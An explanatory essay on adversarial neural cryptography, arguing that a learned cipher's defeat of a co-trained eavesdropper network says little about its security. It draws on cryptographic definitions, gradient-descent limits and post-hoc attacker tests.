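# Why beating a co-trained adversary network is weak evidence of security

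## What is claimed when a learned cipher defeats its eavesdropper

Some neural networks learn to protect information by training against a second network that tries to recover it. For example, a defender may learn to encrypt messages while an attacker learns to read them, or it may learn to remove a person's age or sex from a data record while the attacker learns to guess it. The two train in alternation, and the defender's score improves when the attacker's gets worse. An attacker trained this way is called a co-trained adversary. Training often ends with the attacker beaten, which raises the question of what its failure implies about other attackers. A similar question arises for image classifiers hardened against attack and for language models that testers have probed for bad behaviour.

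Encryption is the best place to begin because cryptographers have exact definitions of what it means for an attacker to fail. Abadi and Andersen, then at Google Brain, started this line of work with *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography* (2016), which tested whether networks could learn to keep a secret from another network without being given an encryption method.

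### Alice, Bob and Eve

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, a programmer feeds it examples, scores its outputs with a second formula, called the loss, and has a computer repeatedly nudge every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, a procedure called gradient descent. After many thousands of steps, the network does the job more or less well, but because nobody programmed a method into it, it can be hard to work out what method it uses.

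Abadi and Andersen trained three networks, named Alice, Bob and Eve after the traditional parties in cryptography problems. Alice turns a message (the plaintext, $P$) and a secret key $K$ into a ciphertext $C$. Bob guesses $P$ from $C$ and $K$, while Eve, the eavesdropper, guesses $P$ from $C$ alone. Eve can listen but cannot alter messages, insert new ones or start a conversation, so the experiment concerns secrecy, not tampering.

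Plaintexts and keys were random strings of $N$ bits, and the set-up assumes a fresh key for every plaintext. Most of the published results are for $N = 16$, which Abadi and Andersen concede may look "suspiciously tiny" to a cryptographer, but they found similar results for 32 and 64. The networks compute with real numbers because gradient descent needs quantities that can change by small amounts. The input bits are encoded as −1 and 1, and Alice outputs $N$ decimals between −1 and 1, many of them not close to either value. Sixteen decimals can hold far more than 16 bits of information, which gives an attacker more to analyze than an ordinary 16-bit ciphertext would.

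Once training stops and the weights are fixed, Alice and Bob together amount to an encryption function and a decryption function: a learned cipher. The scores that shape it are simple. Write $A(P,K)$ for Alice's output, $B(C,K)$ for Bob's and $E(C)$ for Eve's, and let $d$ be the distance between two messages, the sum of the differences at each position, scaled so that a completely wrong bit adds one. Averaged over random plaintexts and keys, the losses of Eve and Bob are

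$$L_E = \mathbb{E}_{P,K}\left[d\big(P,\,E(A(P,K))\big)\right], \qquad L_B = \mathbb{E}_{P,K}\left[d\big(P,\,B(A(P,K),K)\big)\right].$$

Bob's and Eve's reconstruction errors are the average number of plaintext bits each network gets wrong. Bob's error should fall to zero, while Eve's should stay at $N/2$, or 8 bits out of 16, which is the average from random guessing.

Alice and Bob share a loss that combines the two:

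$$L_{AB} = L_B - L_E(O_E).$$

Here $O_E$ is the "optimal Eve", the setting of Eve's weights that minimizes Eve's error against the current Alice. As defined, the objective scores Alice and Bob against the best possible Eve, so they gain nothing if a particular Eve performs badly.

In practice nobody can compute the optimal Eve, so Abadi and Andersen approximated it by training the networks in turns. Alice and Bob trained on one batch of up to 4,096 messages, then Eve trained on two, which gave Eve a slight edge. As they describe the contest, Alice and Bob might first find a trivial code, such as shifting every letter of the alphabet by a fixed amount. When Eve begins to break it, Alice and Bob might move to codes that make better use of the key, until Eve can no longer keep up. In one 16-bit run that they plotted, Bob and Eve both improved for a while, then Eve's progress reversed around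 step 10,000. By about step 15,000, Bob was reading nearly everything and Eve was close to guessing.

They also changed the part of the loss that concerns Eve. Plain subtraction rewards Alice and Bob for making Eve as wrong as possible, and that is the wrong thing to reward. An Eve that gets all sixteen bits wrong has in effect read the message, and need only flip every output to be completely right in the next round. The safe place for Eve is the middle, where the guesses carry no information in either direction. Abadi and Andersen therefore used the penalty

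$$\frac{(N/2 - e)^2}{(N/2)^2},$$

where $e$ is Eve's error. For a 16-bit message the penalty is 0 when Eve gets 8 bits wrong, and it reaches its maximum of 1 both when Eve gets none wrong and when Eve gets all of them wrong. Because of the square, it is lenient near the middle. If Eve gets 7 bits wrong instead of 8, Alice and Bob pay 1/64 of what they would pay for letting Eve read the whole message. The leniency was deliberate, since even a blind guesser is sometimes lucky, but it has a price. Abadi and Andersen report that their finished ciphers typically let Eve recover slightly more than guessing would.

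### What an attacker is allowed to do

Whether a cipher is secure depends on what the attacker has to work with and what counts as a successful attack. The standard definitions are easiest to follow with a very simple cipher as an example.

XOR is an operation on two bits that gives 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The message 0110 XORed with the key 1010 gives 1100, and XORing that with the same key brings back 0110.

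The one-time pad encrypts a message by XORing it with a random key of the same length, and each key is used only once. An eavesdropper who sees 1100 cannot rule out any four-bit message. The message was 0110 if the key was 1010, it was 1111 if the key was 0011, and each of the sixteen possible messages matches exactly one equally likely key. This property is called perfect secrecy, and it holds even against attackers with unlimited computing power. The long key is a drawback, but Claude Shannon proved that any perfectly secret cipher needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages.

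The 2016 experiment meets those conditions, using a fresh random key as long as each message. A perfect solution was therefore available, and Abadi and Andersen designed the networks to be able to compute XOR but did not steer them towards it. The cipher they examined was not XOR. Flipping a single key bit typically changed three to six of the sixteen ciphertext values by a significant amount, whereas XOR would have changed one.

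In a ciphertext-only attack, the attacker sees only encrypted messages. If a cipher replaces each letter with another fixed letter, counting the letters in a long English ciphertext usually reveals which one stands for E.

In a known-plaintext attack, the attacker also has some messages together with their encryptions. An attacker who learns that 0110 was encrypted as 1100 can XOR the two to get the key, 1010, and decrypt anything else encrypted with that key.

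Eve mounts a ciphertext-only attack. *Learning Perfectly Secure Cryptography to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography* (Coutinho, de Oliveira Albuquerque and colleagues, 2018) explains that training uses the true plaintext only to score Eve's guesses and never gives it to the network as an input. Eve can learn from the scores how Alice tends to encrypt, but learns nothing from them about the key used for the current message.

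Under modern definitions, an attacker can break a cipher without recovering the message. In the single-message indistinguishability game, the attacker names two messages of equal length. A referee picks one at random, encrypts it under a fresh random key and gives the attacker the ciphertext, and the attacker guesses which message it was. The attacker's advantage is the distance between its chance of winning and one half, the chance of winning by blind guessing. A cipher passes if every attacker with realistic resources has a negligible advantage. The textbook chapter *The Basics of Provable Security* gives the example of a cipher that only rearranges the bits of a message, in an order determined by the key. The attacker names 0000 and 1111 and wins every time, because rearranging bits does not change how many of them are ones. Against the one-time pad, every attacker's advantage is exactly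 zero.

This game also detects leaks that don't show up in Eve's reconstruction error. Suppose a cipher XORs both bits of a two-bit message with the same key bit. The ciphertext then reveals whether the two message bits are equal, so an attacker who chooses 00 and 01 as the two plaintexts always wins. Yet an Eve who must guess random messages bit by bit still gets half the bits wrong on average, which is no better than chance. Coutinho and colleagues reran the 2016 game and found insecure ciphers with this sort of flaw among the winners. Abadi and Andersen had noted that one could recast Eve's task as telling apart the encryptions of two plaintexts, but they kept to reconstruction.

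Chosen-plaintext security is a stricter standard. The game is the same, except that the attacker can also get other messages of its choice encrypted under the same key. Cash (2021) gives a realistic case in *Randomized Encryption and Chosen-Plaintext Attack Security*, lecture notes from the University of Chicago. A web server encrypts each new user's name and password and sends the result to a database. An attacker who can watch that link can open accounts, perhaps thousands, and see the ciphertexts of names and passwords it chose.

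The one-time pad shows how different these two standards are. It is perfect in the single-message game, but it fails completely if the attacker gets one extra encryption under the same key. The attacker asks for the encryption of 0110, then submits 0110 and 0000 as the two messages and checks whether the same ciphertext comes back. Cash proves that an attacker with two queries can do this to any deterministic cipher, one that always turns the same message and key into the same ciphertext. The learned cipher of 2016 is deterministic because Abadi and Andersen left out the random extra input, so no amount of training could have given it chosen-plaintext security. They did not claim that it had this security, and because they assumed a fresh key for each message, chosen-plaintext security was outside the scope of their experiment.

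Coutinho and colleagues call their harder version of the game a chosen-plaintext attack, but it is the single-message indistinguishability game. Eve chooses two plaintexts, then receives one ciphertext and no other encryptions under that key. A cipher can be completely secure in this game and still be broken by an attacker with one additional query.

### One attacker and every attacker

Both of these standards are statements about all attackers. Written out, a cipher is secure in a given game if

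$$\text{for every attacker } \mathcal{A} \text{ running in time at most } t: \quad \text{advantage}(\mathcal{A}) \le \varepsilon,$$

with $t$ very large and $\varepsilon$ very small. Cash uses $2^{100}$ as an example of a time bound, and stresses that the definition covers any strategy at all within the bound, including strategies that nobody has thought of yet. (For the one-time pad, used once, the bound is unnecessary. Practical ciphers with short keys need it.)

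While the cryptographer's claim covers every attacker, a training run shows only that one particular Eve, found by gradient descent while Alice and Bob were also changing, had an average error close to $N/2$.

The ideal loss $L_{AB}$ falls between the two. The optimal Eve has the best possible weights for one network design, so beating it would mean beating every attacker that design can express, at least when attackers are scored by average error on random messages. That would be a useful result, but the training procedure doesn't establish it, because alternating training produces only one setting of Eve's weights and doesn't guarantee that this setting is close to the best.

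The tolerances also differ widely. For a 16-bit run to count as initially successful, Abadi and Andersen required Bob's error to fall to 0.05 bits and Eve's to rise to about 7.3. An Eve at 7.3 gets 8.7 of the 16 bits right, or about 54 per cent. An attacker can easily use such an Eve to play the single-message game. The attacker submits a random message and the same message with every bit flipped, gives Eve the ciphertext, picks one position at random, and chooses the message that agrees with Eve's guess there, treating a decimal guess as odds. This wins about 54 per cent of the time, an advantage of roughly 0.04. Cash counts an advantage of $2^{-50}$ as a complete break. So by the standard definition, a cipher at the threshold is already broken by the adversary it was supposed to have beaten. Individual runs may end with Eve's error closer to 8, but new Eves that Abadi and Andersen trained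 against the finished ciphers got their error below 7.3.

People were inferring that a cipher is secure against all attackers from the failure of one long before neural networks. In *Schneier's Law*, Schneier observes that anyone can create an algorithm "that he himself can't break", and quotes Charles Babbage in 1864 on amateurs' conviction that nobody else can break their ciphers. Schneier objects to people treating their own failure to break a cipher as evidence that it is unbreakable, and suggests asking what else they have broken. A co-trained Eve would have broken only earlier codes by the same Alice and Bob.

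Abadi and Andersen acknowledged that their model of the adversary "avoids quantification" and "results in much weaker guarantees" than classical cryptography gives. They also thought that it "may sometimes be appropriate", and gave the good example of a large network in which one component must not rely on some piece of the input, perhaps because of concerns about privacy or discrimination. It is difficult to determine what the component relies on by inspecting it. One can instead treat the component as Eve and train the rest of the network to encrypt whatever it should not use. Conventional ciphers fit badly into such a system because they are generally not differentiable, so gradient descent cannot work through them to learn what needs hiding.

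If the claim is only about one attacker, and that attacker is a component present during training, then beating it in training is the right kind of evidence. This holds only while the component stays the same. If someone later retrains it for a new task, the system faces an attacker it was not trained against.

Coutinho and colleagues are harsher, writing that being secure against another neural network "means nothing in terms of real security". This is fair as a criticism of the claim that a cipher is secure against all attackers, since no number of failures by one Eve can establish that. Taken literally, it goes a little too far. If Eve can learn to break letter-shifting codes and similar ciphers in the time available, her failure to break a cipher at least rules those out, which we couldn't do if the cipher hadn't been tested against any attacker.

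Ten years on, papers still make both the bold and the careful version of the claim. *Urea‐Formaldehyde Resin Confined Silicon Nanodots Composites*, a materials-science paper from early 2026, trains an Alice, a Bob and an Eve with the joint loss $L_B + \max(0, M - L_E)$, whose second term penalises Alice and Bob only while Eve's loss is below a fixed margin $M$. The paper describes this penalty as "forcing the system to learn a more secure encryption scheme". Alice and Bob get two training cycles for each one of Eve's, whereas Abadi and Andersen used the reverse ratio to favour the attacker. This gives Eve less chance to catch up, so its defeat is weaker evidence of security.

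*Leakage-Aware Encrypted Semantic Communication with Key-Conditioned Signal Perturbation* (2026) makes far more cautious claims. In its system, Alice adds interference that depends on the key, and Bob uses the key to cancel it. The tests show that the interference degrades what an Eve without the key can reconstruct, if Eve does not adapt to the defence. The paper states, "We do not claim cryptographic indistinguishability", and adds that an adaptive Eve, which the tests did not include, might learn to suppress the interference.

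## Find out why the eavesdropper failed

Security is only one possible reason for an Eve to end training at chance level. The ciphertext may contain nothing usable without the key. Or it may contain plenty that Eve missed because Alice kept changing the code, Eve's network was too small to compute the answer, Eve's loss gave no credit for what had leaked, or gradient descent failed to find a solution the network could represent. In all of these cases, Eve gets about 8 of 16 bits wrong.

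### A moving target

Alternating training only approximates the best possible Eve, because Alice keeps changing. Even at the largest batch size, Eve trains on only 8,192 messages and updates its weights twice before the cipher changes. Successive versions of the cipher are similar, so much of what Eve learns carries over. But Eve's error during training still measures how well it keeps up with Alice's changes, and Eve might do much better against a fixed Alice.

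Abadi and Andersen gave Eve at most two training steps for each one of Alice and Bob's so that it would not become too specialized to Alice's exact current weights. This is sensible for training a good Alice, but a test of the cipher should use an attacker that specializes in the exact cipher in use. They also kept the step size constant throughout so that each network could keep responding to the others.

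One might hope that the contest settles at an equilibrium, a state in which neither side can improve by changing alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that an equilibrium can exist without training ever reaching it, and uses a bilinear game as its example. In the simplest game of this kind, one player picks a number $x$ and tries to make the product $xy$ small, while the other picks $y$ and tries to make it large. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. If both players follow their gradients at the same time with step size $\eta$, then

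$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x, \qquad x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2 + y^2),$$

so every step takes them further from the equilibrium. If they take turns, as Alice, Bob and Eve do, they circle around it without arriving. Networks with hundreds of weights may behave better than this, and the 2016 training curves do flatten out. But a flat curve doesn't establish that Eve has reached its best.

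In Abadi and Andersen's experiments with public-key encryption, everyone could see the key Alice encrypted with, but only Bob held the matching secret key. Alice and Bob often appeared to have learned to communicate secretly, but when the experimenters reset Eve and retrained it on the finished cipher, it could decrypt messages nearly as well as Bob. The new Eve had the same layers and loss as the old one, but it started with fresh weights and trained against an opponent that no longer changed. In those runs, the first Eve's failure was therefore not evidence of a strong cipher.

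### The size and shape of Eve

For 16-bit messages, the 2016 Eve computes 32 weighted sums of the ciphertext values, then slides a few small filters along those sums to produce its 16 guesses. Going by the layer sizes, Eve has 556 weights, excluding constant terms, and each guess depends on at most five of the sums. Alice and Bob have 1,068 each because their first layer also takes in the key.

Eve has the same kind of layers as Alice but a very different task. Alice only has to compute the cipher, while Eve has to undo it without the key, which takes enormously more work for any good cipher. An Eve of Alice's size could fail against a cipher that a somewhat larger network would break.

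A theorem about image generators shows how much a small attacker can miss. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator learns to produce fake data, such as photographs, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The generator wins when the discriminator can do no better than guess. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, a discriminator with $p$ weights cannot tell the whole range of real photographs from a fixed random collection of about $p/\varepsilon^2$ of them. Here $\varepsilon$ is the smallest difference in the discriminator's average output that counts as telling them apart. A generator could therefore win by memorizing that many photographs and repeating them.

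The proof uses a counting argument. Any one discriminator's average output on a large random sample is very likely to be close to its average over the full distribution. There are roughly exponentially many meaningfully different networks with $p$ weights, so a sample somewhat larger than $p/\varepsilon^2$ is representative for all of them at once. Showing the discriminator more real photographs doesn't help, because the limit comes from its size.

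The same counting works for ciphers. Suppose Alice holds a fixed list of random 64-bit pads, and the key merely picks which pad to XOR with the message. An Eve of the 2016 design for 64-bit messages has 8,236 weights. To keep every such Eve within one percentage point of chance, the list needs about $8{,}236/0.01^2$ pads, or 82 million. Allow a thousand times as many to cover the constants, and the list still contains only about one in 200 million of the possible pads. An attacker who has the list wins the single-message indistinguishability game almost every time: XOR the ciphertext with the first of the two messages, and check whether the result is on the list. So this cipher defeats every Eve of that size, including the optimal one, and is worthless. (No network as small as the 2016 Alice could store such a list. The example concerns what follows logically from beating small attackers.)

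*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) proved that for any two different distributions, even the family of single-neuron discriminators contains one whose average output differs between them. This is compatible with the previous result because the difference can be far smaller than $\varepsilon$. A small attacker may therefore be able to detect a leak in principle but unable to use it.

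### The loss Eve trains on

Eve's loss adds up the errors on individual bits over uniformly random messages, so the best Eve can do on each bit depends only on the probability that the bit is 1 given the ciphertext. If that probability is one half for every bit considered separately, Eve's expected error is exactly $N/2$ whatever it outputs, and more training or computing power cannot reduce it.

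A cipher can leak almost everything and still meet this condition. Suppose Alice extends the earlier two-bit example to 64 bits, XORing every bit with the same key bit. The message must then be either the ciphertext itself or the ciphertext with every bit flipped. If the message were English text, Eve could tell which was right because the other would be gibberish, but she can't do this when messages are uniformly random.

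In theory, the squared penalty in Alice and Bob's loss offers some protection here. An Eve that repeats the ciphertext gets every bit right half the time and every bit wrong the other half. Abadi and Andersen designed the penalty to apply to each message separately, so Alice and Bob would get the maximum penalty each time. But training doesn't push Eve to guess that way, because its loss is the same for every possible guess. Coutinho and colleagues found that adversarial training does produce ciphers that leak relations between bits.

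### A code that gradient descent cannot learn

Alice learns about Eve only through gradients. At each step, the computer passes a calculation back through Eve's network to work out how a small change in each of Alice's weights would alter Eve's error, then moves Alice's weights so as to bring that error closer to chance. A cipher that leaks nothing brings this process to rest. So does a cipher that leaks everything in a form on which Eve makes no progress. (Some image classifiers hold off gradient-based attacks in a similar way, by giving the attacker useless gradients.)

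An artificial cipher shows how far apart these two cases can be. It has no key at all. The message is a single bit, $p$, and Alice's weights contain a fixed string $s$ of 64 bits. For each message, Alice takes a fresh random 64-bit string $r$ and sends

$$C = \big(r,\; p \oplus \langle s, r\rangle\big).$$

Here $\oplus$ is XOR, and $\langle s, r\rangle$ is the parity of $r$ at the positions where $s$ has a 1, which is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. In a four-bit version with $s = 0110$ and $r = 1011$, the second and third bits of $r$ are 0 and 1, so the parity is 1 and Alice flips the message bit before sending it. Bob's weights also contain $s$, so Bob can recompute the parity and flip the bit back. Bob and Eve receive the same input, so Bob's only advantage is having the right weights.

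To read the messages, Eve has to learn an unknown parity function. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, tried to teach this task to ordinary networks. They drew a random $d$-bit string $s$ and trained a network with $10d$ hidden units to predict the parity of the bits that $s$ selects from random inputs. The network was big enough to represent any such parity, but the task got harder as $d$ grew. At around $d = 30$, the network still did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

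Gradient descent looks for small changes to the weights that make the output agree better with the target on average. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated with each other, and nothing that a network computes can correlate noticeably with more than a few of the $2^d$ candidates. For almost every $s$, the gradient is therefore nearly the same, and gives hardly any indication of which $s$ is the right one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the variance of the gradient over the choice of $s$ is at most

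$$\frac{G^2}{2^d},$$

where $G$ bounds how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. For $d = 64$, the part of the gradient that depends on $s$ typically has a size of at most $G/2^{32}$, or about a four-billionth of $G$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds numbers off at about one part in 17 million. The theorem holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider Eve would face the same obstacle.

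The cipher can nevertheless be broken by Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous linear equations. An attacker who knows both the message bit $p$ and the ciphertext can XOR $p$ with the last bit of the ciphertext to get $\langle s, r\rangle$, which gives one linear equation in the 64 unknown bits of $s$. Sixty-four independent equations determine $s$, but some random equations follow from earlier ones, so an attacker needs about 66 known pairs on average. Solving them takes about $64^3$, or 260,000, bit operations, which is trivial for a modern computer. Eve's training procedure scores each guess against the true message, so it also has access to known pairs, and a single batch of 4,096 messages contains about sixty times as many as elimination needs.

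Gradient descent can learn parities under some conditions. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that a network trained by stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities. The network has to start from specially constructed weights, which make the training steps carry out that algorithm. The result does not hold when gradients are averaged over large enough batches with a little noise added. Abbe and Sandon also show that under those conditions a network with random starting weights fails on a typical parity.

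*Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that the theorem about the variance of the gradient gives a strong intuition for why training fails but doesn't prove that stochastic gradient descent must fail, because the right algorithm could still reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual inputs.

The theorem covers a randomly chosen $s$, but Alice's $s$ is fixed. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that for any fixed parity, a standard network with one hidden layer, random starting weights and slightly noisy gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of bits in the parity. With ordinary settings, the proof's guarantee applies only to parities of at least several hundred bits, so the case for the 64-bit cipher rests more on the 2017 experiments. Those experiments suggest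 that an ordinary Eve will probably fail, but nobody has proved that every such Eve must.

An Eve at chance level does not rule out the parity cipher, but there is good reason to doubt that training would find it. Bob also has to learn $s$, from the same inputs and by the same method, so a Bob starting from scratch would be as stuck as Eve. Alice and Bob would have to build up the parity together, perhaps adding one or two positions at a time, while staying ahead of Eve. That seems unlikely, but the training result does not exclude it, or exclude less extreme ciphers that are hard to break by gradient descent and easy to break by some other method.

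An easy precaution is to run the same Eve against a fixed cipher with a known attack. If Eve does no better than chance there too, its failure against Alice is barely evidence of security.

### Information that an attacker can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition that helps to separate these cases. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the family of predictors available to some attacker. A predictor $q$ gives the answer $y$ the probability $q(y)$ before the attacker has seen anything, and $q(y \mid x)$ after it has seen $x$. The attacker's uncertainty before and after is

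$$U_{\text{before}} = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y)\big], \qquad U_{\text{after}} = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid x)\big],$$

and the usable information is the difference, $U_{\text{before}} - U_{\text{after}}$. In words, it is the amount by which seeing $x$ improves the best prediction that the family can make.

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information, which doesn't depend on how hard a computation is. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted encrypted messages. These carry a lot of Shannon information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but an ordinary reader can use almost none of it. Decrypting the messages creates usable information, even though processing a message can never add Shannon information.

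With a one-time pad, the ciphertext is statistically independent of the message, so the usable information is zero for every family of attackers. With the parity cipher, the ciphertext completely determines the message bit, and the usable information is one bit for any family that includes the right parity function. Eve extracts nothing from the parity cipher, even though Eve's own family may well include that function.

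The definition refers to the best predictor in the family, but training finds only some predictor in the family. Apart from sampling error, a trained attacker's remaining uncertainty can be higher than $U_{\text{after}}$ but never lower, so the information it extracts is a lower bound on what the family could extract. The bound is positive when an Eve succeeds, which proves a leak, but it is zero when an Eve fails, which adds nothing because usable information cannot be negative. Xu and colleagues remark that in practice one can search the family efficiently, for instance by gradient descent, an assumption that is often reasonable but fails for parities.

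The choice of family also matters in practice. Xu and colleagues tested data features that earlier methods had trained to hide sensitive attributes from one family of networks. Other families could usually extract more information about those attributes.

### A neural key exchange from 2002

Cryptographers had met this problem well before researchers trained Alice, Bob and Eve as neural networks. In January 2002 the physicists Ido Kanter, Wolfgang Kinzel and Eran Kanter proposed a way for two parties to agree on a secret key over a public channel. Each party runs a small neural network with secret random weights. In every round, both networks receive the same public random input and each party announces its network's one-bit output. The parties then adjust their weights by a rule that depends on whether the bits match. Eventually the two sets of weights coincide up to sign, and the parties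 turn them into a key. As evidence of security, the physicists reported that an eavesdropper who ran an identical network and tried a variety of learning rules failed to synchronize with the two parties in time.

Later that year Klimov, Mityagin and Shamir, in *Analysis of Neural Cryptography*, worked out why. They analyzed an equivalent version in which the parties update only when their output bits agree. By sitting out the other rounds, the parties avoid many harmful updates, while the eavesdropper has to move whenever they do. Suppose each network has two hidden units, and each unit matches its counterpart with probability $q$. The two parties then make matching updates with probability

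$$\frac{q^2}{q^2 + (1-q)^2},$$

and the eavesdropper matches them with probability only $q$. At $q = 0.8$ that is 94 per cent against 80 per cent. Once the eavesdropper gets fairly close, its updates tend to push it away again.

This failure was reproducible and had a mathematical explanation. Most failed Eves are not understood that well. The scheme was still insecure. Klimov and colleagues call resistance to such an attacker necessary but "far from being sufficient", and they broke the scheme in three other ways.

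One attack bred a population of up to about 2,500 copies of the same network and deleted those whose outputs stopped matching. In more than half of the tests, at least one copy synchronized before the two parties had fully done so themselves. Another attack changed one rule, so that when the attacker's output was wrong, it flipped the hidden unit that had been closest to a tie and then updated as usual. With 100 random starting points, at least one attacker synchronized before the second party more than 90 per cent of the time. The last attack kept a running probability for every possible value of every weight, and in most cases it identified the key with near certainty. The first two attacks used the same network that had failed as an eavesdropper, with a better training procedure.

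### Neural networks as codebreakers

How much weight to give Eve's failure also depends on how good such networks generally are at breaking ciphers. Xiao, Hao and Yao (2019), in *Neural Cryptanalysis*, proposed rating secret commercial ciphers by how hard it is for a neural network to mimic them. This has the same weakness as inferring security from Eve's failure, because a high rating could result from a strong cipher or from a network that is bad at mimicking ciphers.

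Neural networks usually seem to mimic ciphers poorly. Bellini, Hambitzer and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of the Use of Neural Networks in Black Box Cryptanalysis*, reviewed attempts to attack ciphers by training networks on input and output alone, and found none that had outperformed conventional attacks. They argue that the resources needed for training grow exponentially with the number of input bits that influence each output bit. Irrelevant input bits increase them further, because the network has to learn which ones to ignore.

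Their main example is AES, the standard cipher that protects much of the world's data. Its 128-bit version scrambles the input in ten rounds. After two rounds, each output bit depends on only 32 of the 128 input bits, yet no neural network had emulated even two rounds. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) puts the best known attack on five rounds at roughly $2^{16}$ operations, a trivial amount of work. So a cipher can be far too hard for a network like Eve and still be very weak by a cryptographer's standards.

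Networks do better when a human expert prepares the problem for them. *SoK* (2024), by Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, surveys work that began in 2019, when Aron Gohr attacked reduced versions of the small cipher Speck. Gohr's networks received pairs of ciphertexts and learned to tell whether the two plaintexts differed by a pattern the analyst had chosen in advance. Against eight of Speck's 22 rounds, they were more accurate than the purely conventional equivalent, and they helped speed up a key-recovery attack on eleven rounds. Eve has no chosen plaintexts and no expert to help her. Even these methods do not extend to full-strength ciphers, according to the review *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026).

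Abadi and Andersen thought neural networks were unlikely to become great at cryptanalysis. That still looks right for networks that learn a decryption function directly from examples. Language models are also neural networks, but they attack ciphers differently. Fluri and colleagues gave five language models the source code of published ciphers and related schemes, mostly entries to standards competitions run by the US standards institute NIST, and had them write attack programs. A program counted as a success only if it won a formal security game against fresh random keys.

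Of the 49 schemes with known practical breaks, the weakest model broke 32 and the strongest 42. Some of these successes probably came from memorization, since the breaks had been published, but the models also found attacks that appear to be new. Two models independently found a way to recover the full 128-bit key of the encryption scheme SpoC with two queries. The models also broke between 6 and 12 schemes for which Fluri and colleagues had found no published practical attack.

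These models can read how a cipher works and choose a method to suit it, whereas Eve can only adjust its weights. Such a model could probably break the parity cipher easily, since it would need to recognize a system of linear equations and write a few dozen lines of code to solve it.

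## Train new eavesdroppers against the finished cipher

Eve may have failed only because Alice kept changing. To check, the tester freezes Alice and Bob, discards the old Eve, and trains a new one from random weights against the frozen cipher. The new Eve is a post-hoc attacker, meaning one trained or designed after the defender has stopped changing. The test takes little extra work because the code for training Eve already exists and the frozen Alice can encrypt as many random messages as Eve needs.

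### The 2016 result

Abadi and Andersen included this test in their original experiment. They ran the 16-bit training twenty times, allowing each run 150,000 steps to reach the required errors for Bob and Eve, and six runs failed. For each of the other fourteen, they reset Eve five times, trained each new Eve for up to 250,000 steps, and recorded the best result of the five.

The new Eves' errors fell below the training threshold of 7.3 bits against all fourteen ciphers. They ranged from 4.67 to 6.97 bits, with a mean of 6.1, compared with 8 for blind guessing. An Eve with an error of 6.1 bits gets about 62 per cent of the bits right, and one with an error of 4.67 gets 71 per cent.

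Abadi and Andersen then counted a run as a success if the best new Eve still got at least 6 bits wrong on average, a definition they describe as somewhat arbitrary. Ten of the twenty runs passed, but none would have if they had kept the threshold at 7.3. With batches of 512 messages instead of 4,096, only a third passed at the 6-bit threshold. Both thresholds are very lenient by a cryptographer's standards. An Eve that gets 6.1 bits wrong on average can win the single-message indistinguishability game 62 per cent of the time, using the earlier trick of submitting a random message and its bit-flipped twin.

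Schneier (2016) wrote in *Teaching a Neural Network to Encrypt* that the algorithm "isn't any good" and called it a perfect example of Schneier's Law. That is a little unfair, since the experimenters partly broke their own ciphers and published the numbers.

In the public-key version, new Eves often decrypted nearly as well as Bob, but one run held out against five resets of Eve. Abadi and Andersen still doubted that it was secure. They thought Alice and Bob had most likely found some "security by obscurity", because the networks could not learn general versions of the arithmetic behind real public-key encryption. When they trained Alice and Bob further, Eve learned to decrypt the messages, though they could not rule out that the networks had briefly found something hard to invert.

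### From wrong bits to leaked bits

An error of 6.1 bits is hard to interpret by itself, but Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts it into a minimum amount of leaked information.

Suppose Eve guesses one message bit and is wrong with probability $p$. Anyone who has Eve's guess is missing only the answer to one question, which is whether the guess is right. On average, that answer carries

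$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information, so the remaining uncertainty about the message bit is at most $h(p)$. This is 1 when $p$ is one half, and 0 when Eve is always right or always wrong.

A message of $N$ independent, evenly random bits starts with $N$ bits of uncertainty. After Eve sees the ciphertext, the uncertainty about the whole message is at most the sum of the uncertainties about its bits. If Eve's average error is $e$, that sum is largest when the errors fall equally on all positions, because $h$ curves downwards. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most $N\,h(e/N)$, and the information that the ciphertext leaks about the message satisfies

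$$I(P;C) \;\ge\; N\left[1 - h\!\left(\frac{e}{N}\right)\right].$$

For $e = 6.1$ and $N = 16$, Eve is wrong on a fraction 0.381 of the bits, and $h(0.381)$ is about 0.959. The leak is at least $16 \times 0.041$, or 0.66 bits per message. Here are the other values from the experiment:

| Eve's error, out of 16 bits | Bits right | Minimum leak per message |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (chance) | 50% | 0 |
| 7.3 (training threshold) | 54% | 0.09 bits |
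| 6.97 (strongest cipher) | 56% | 0.19 bits |
| 6.1 (mean) | 62% | 0.66 bits |
| 4.67 (weakest cipher) | 71% | 2.1 bits |

Eve's outputs are decimals, but the calculation still works. If each output sets the probability of drawing a 1 for that bit, the expected number of wrong bits equals the error that Abadi and Andersen measured.

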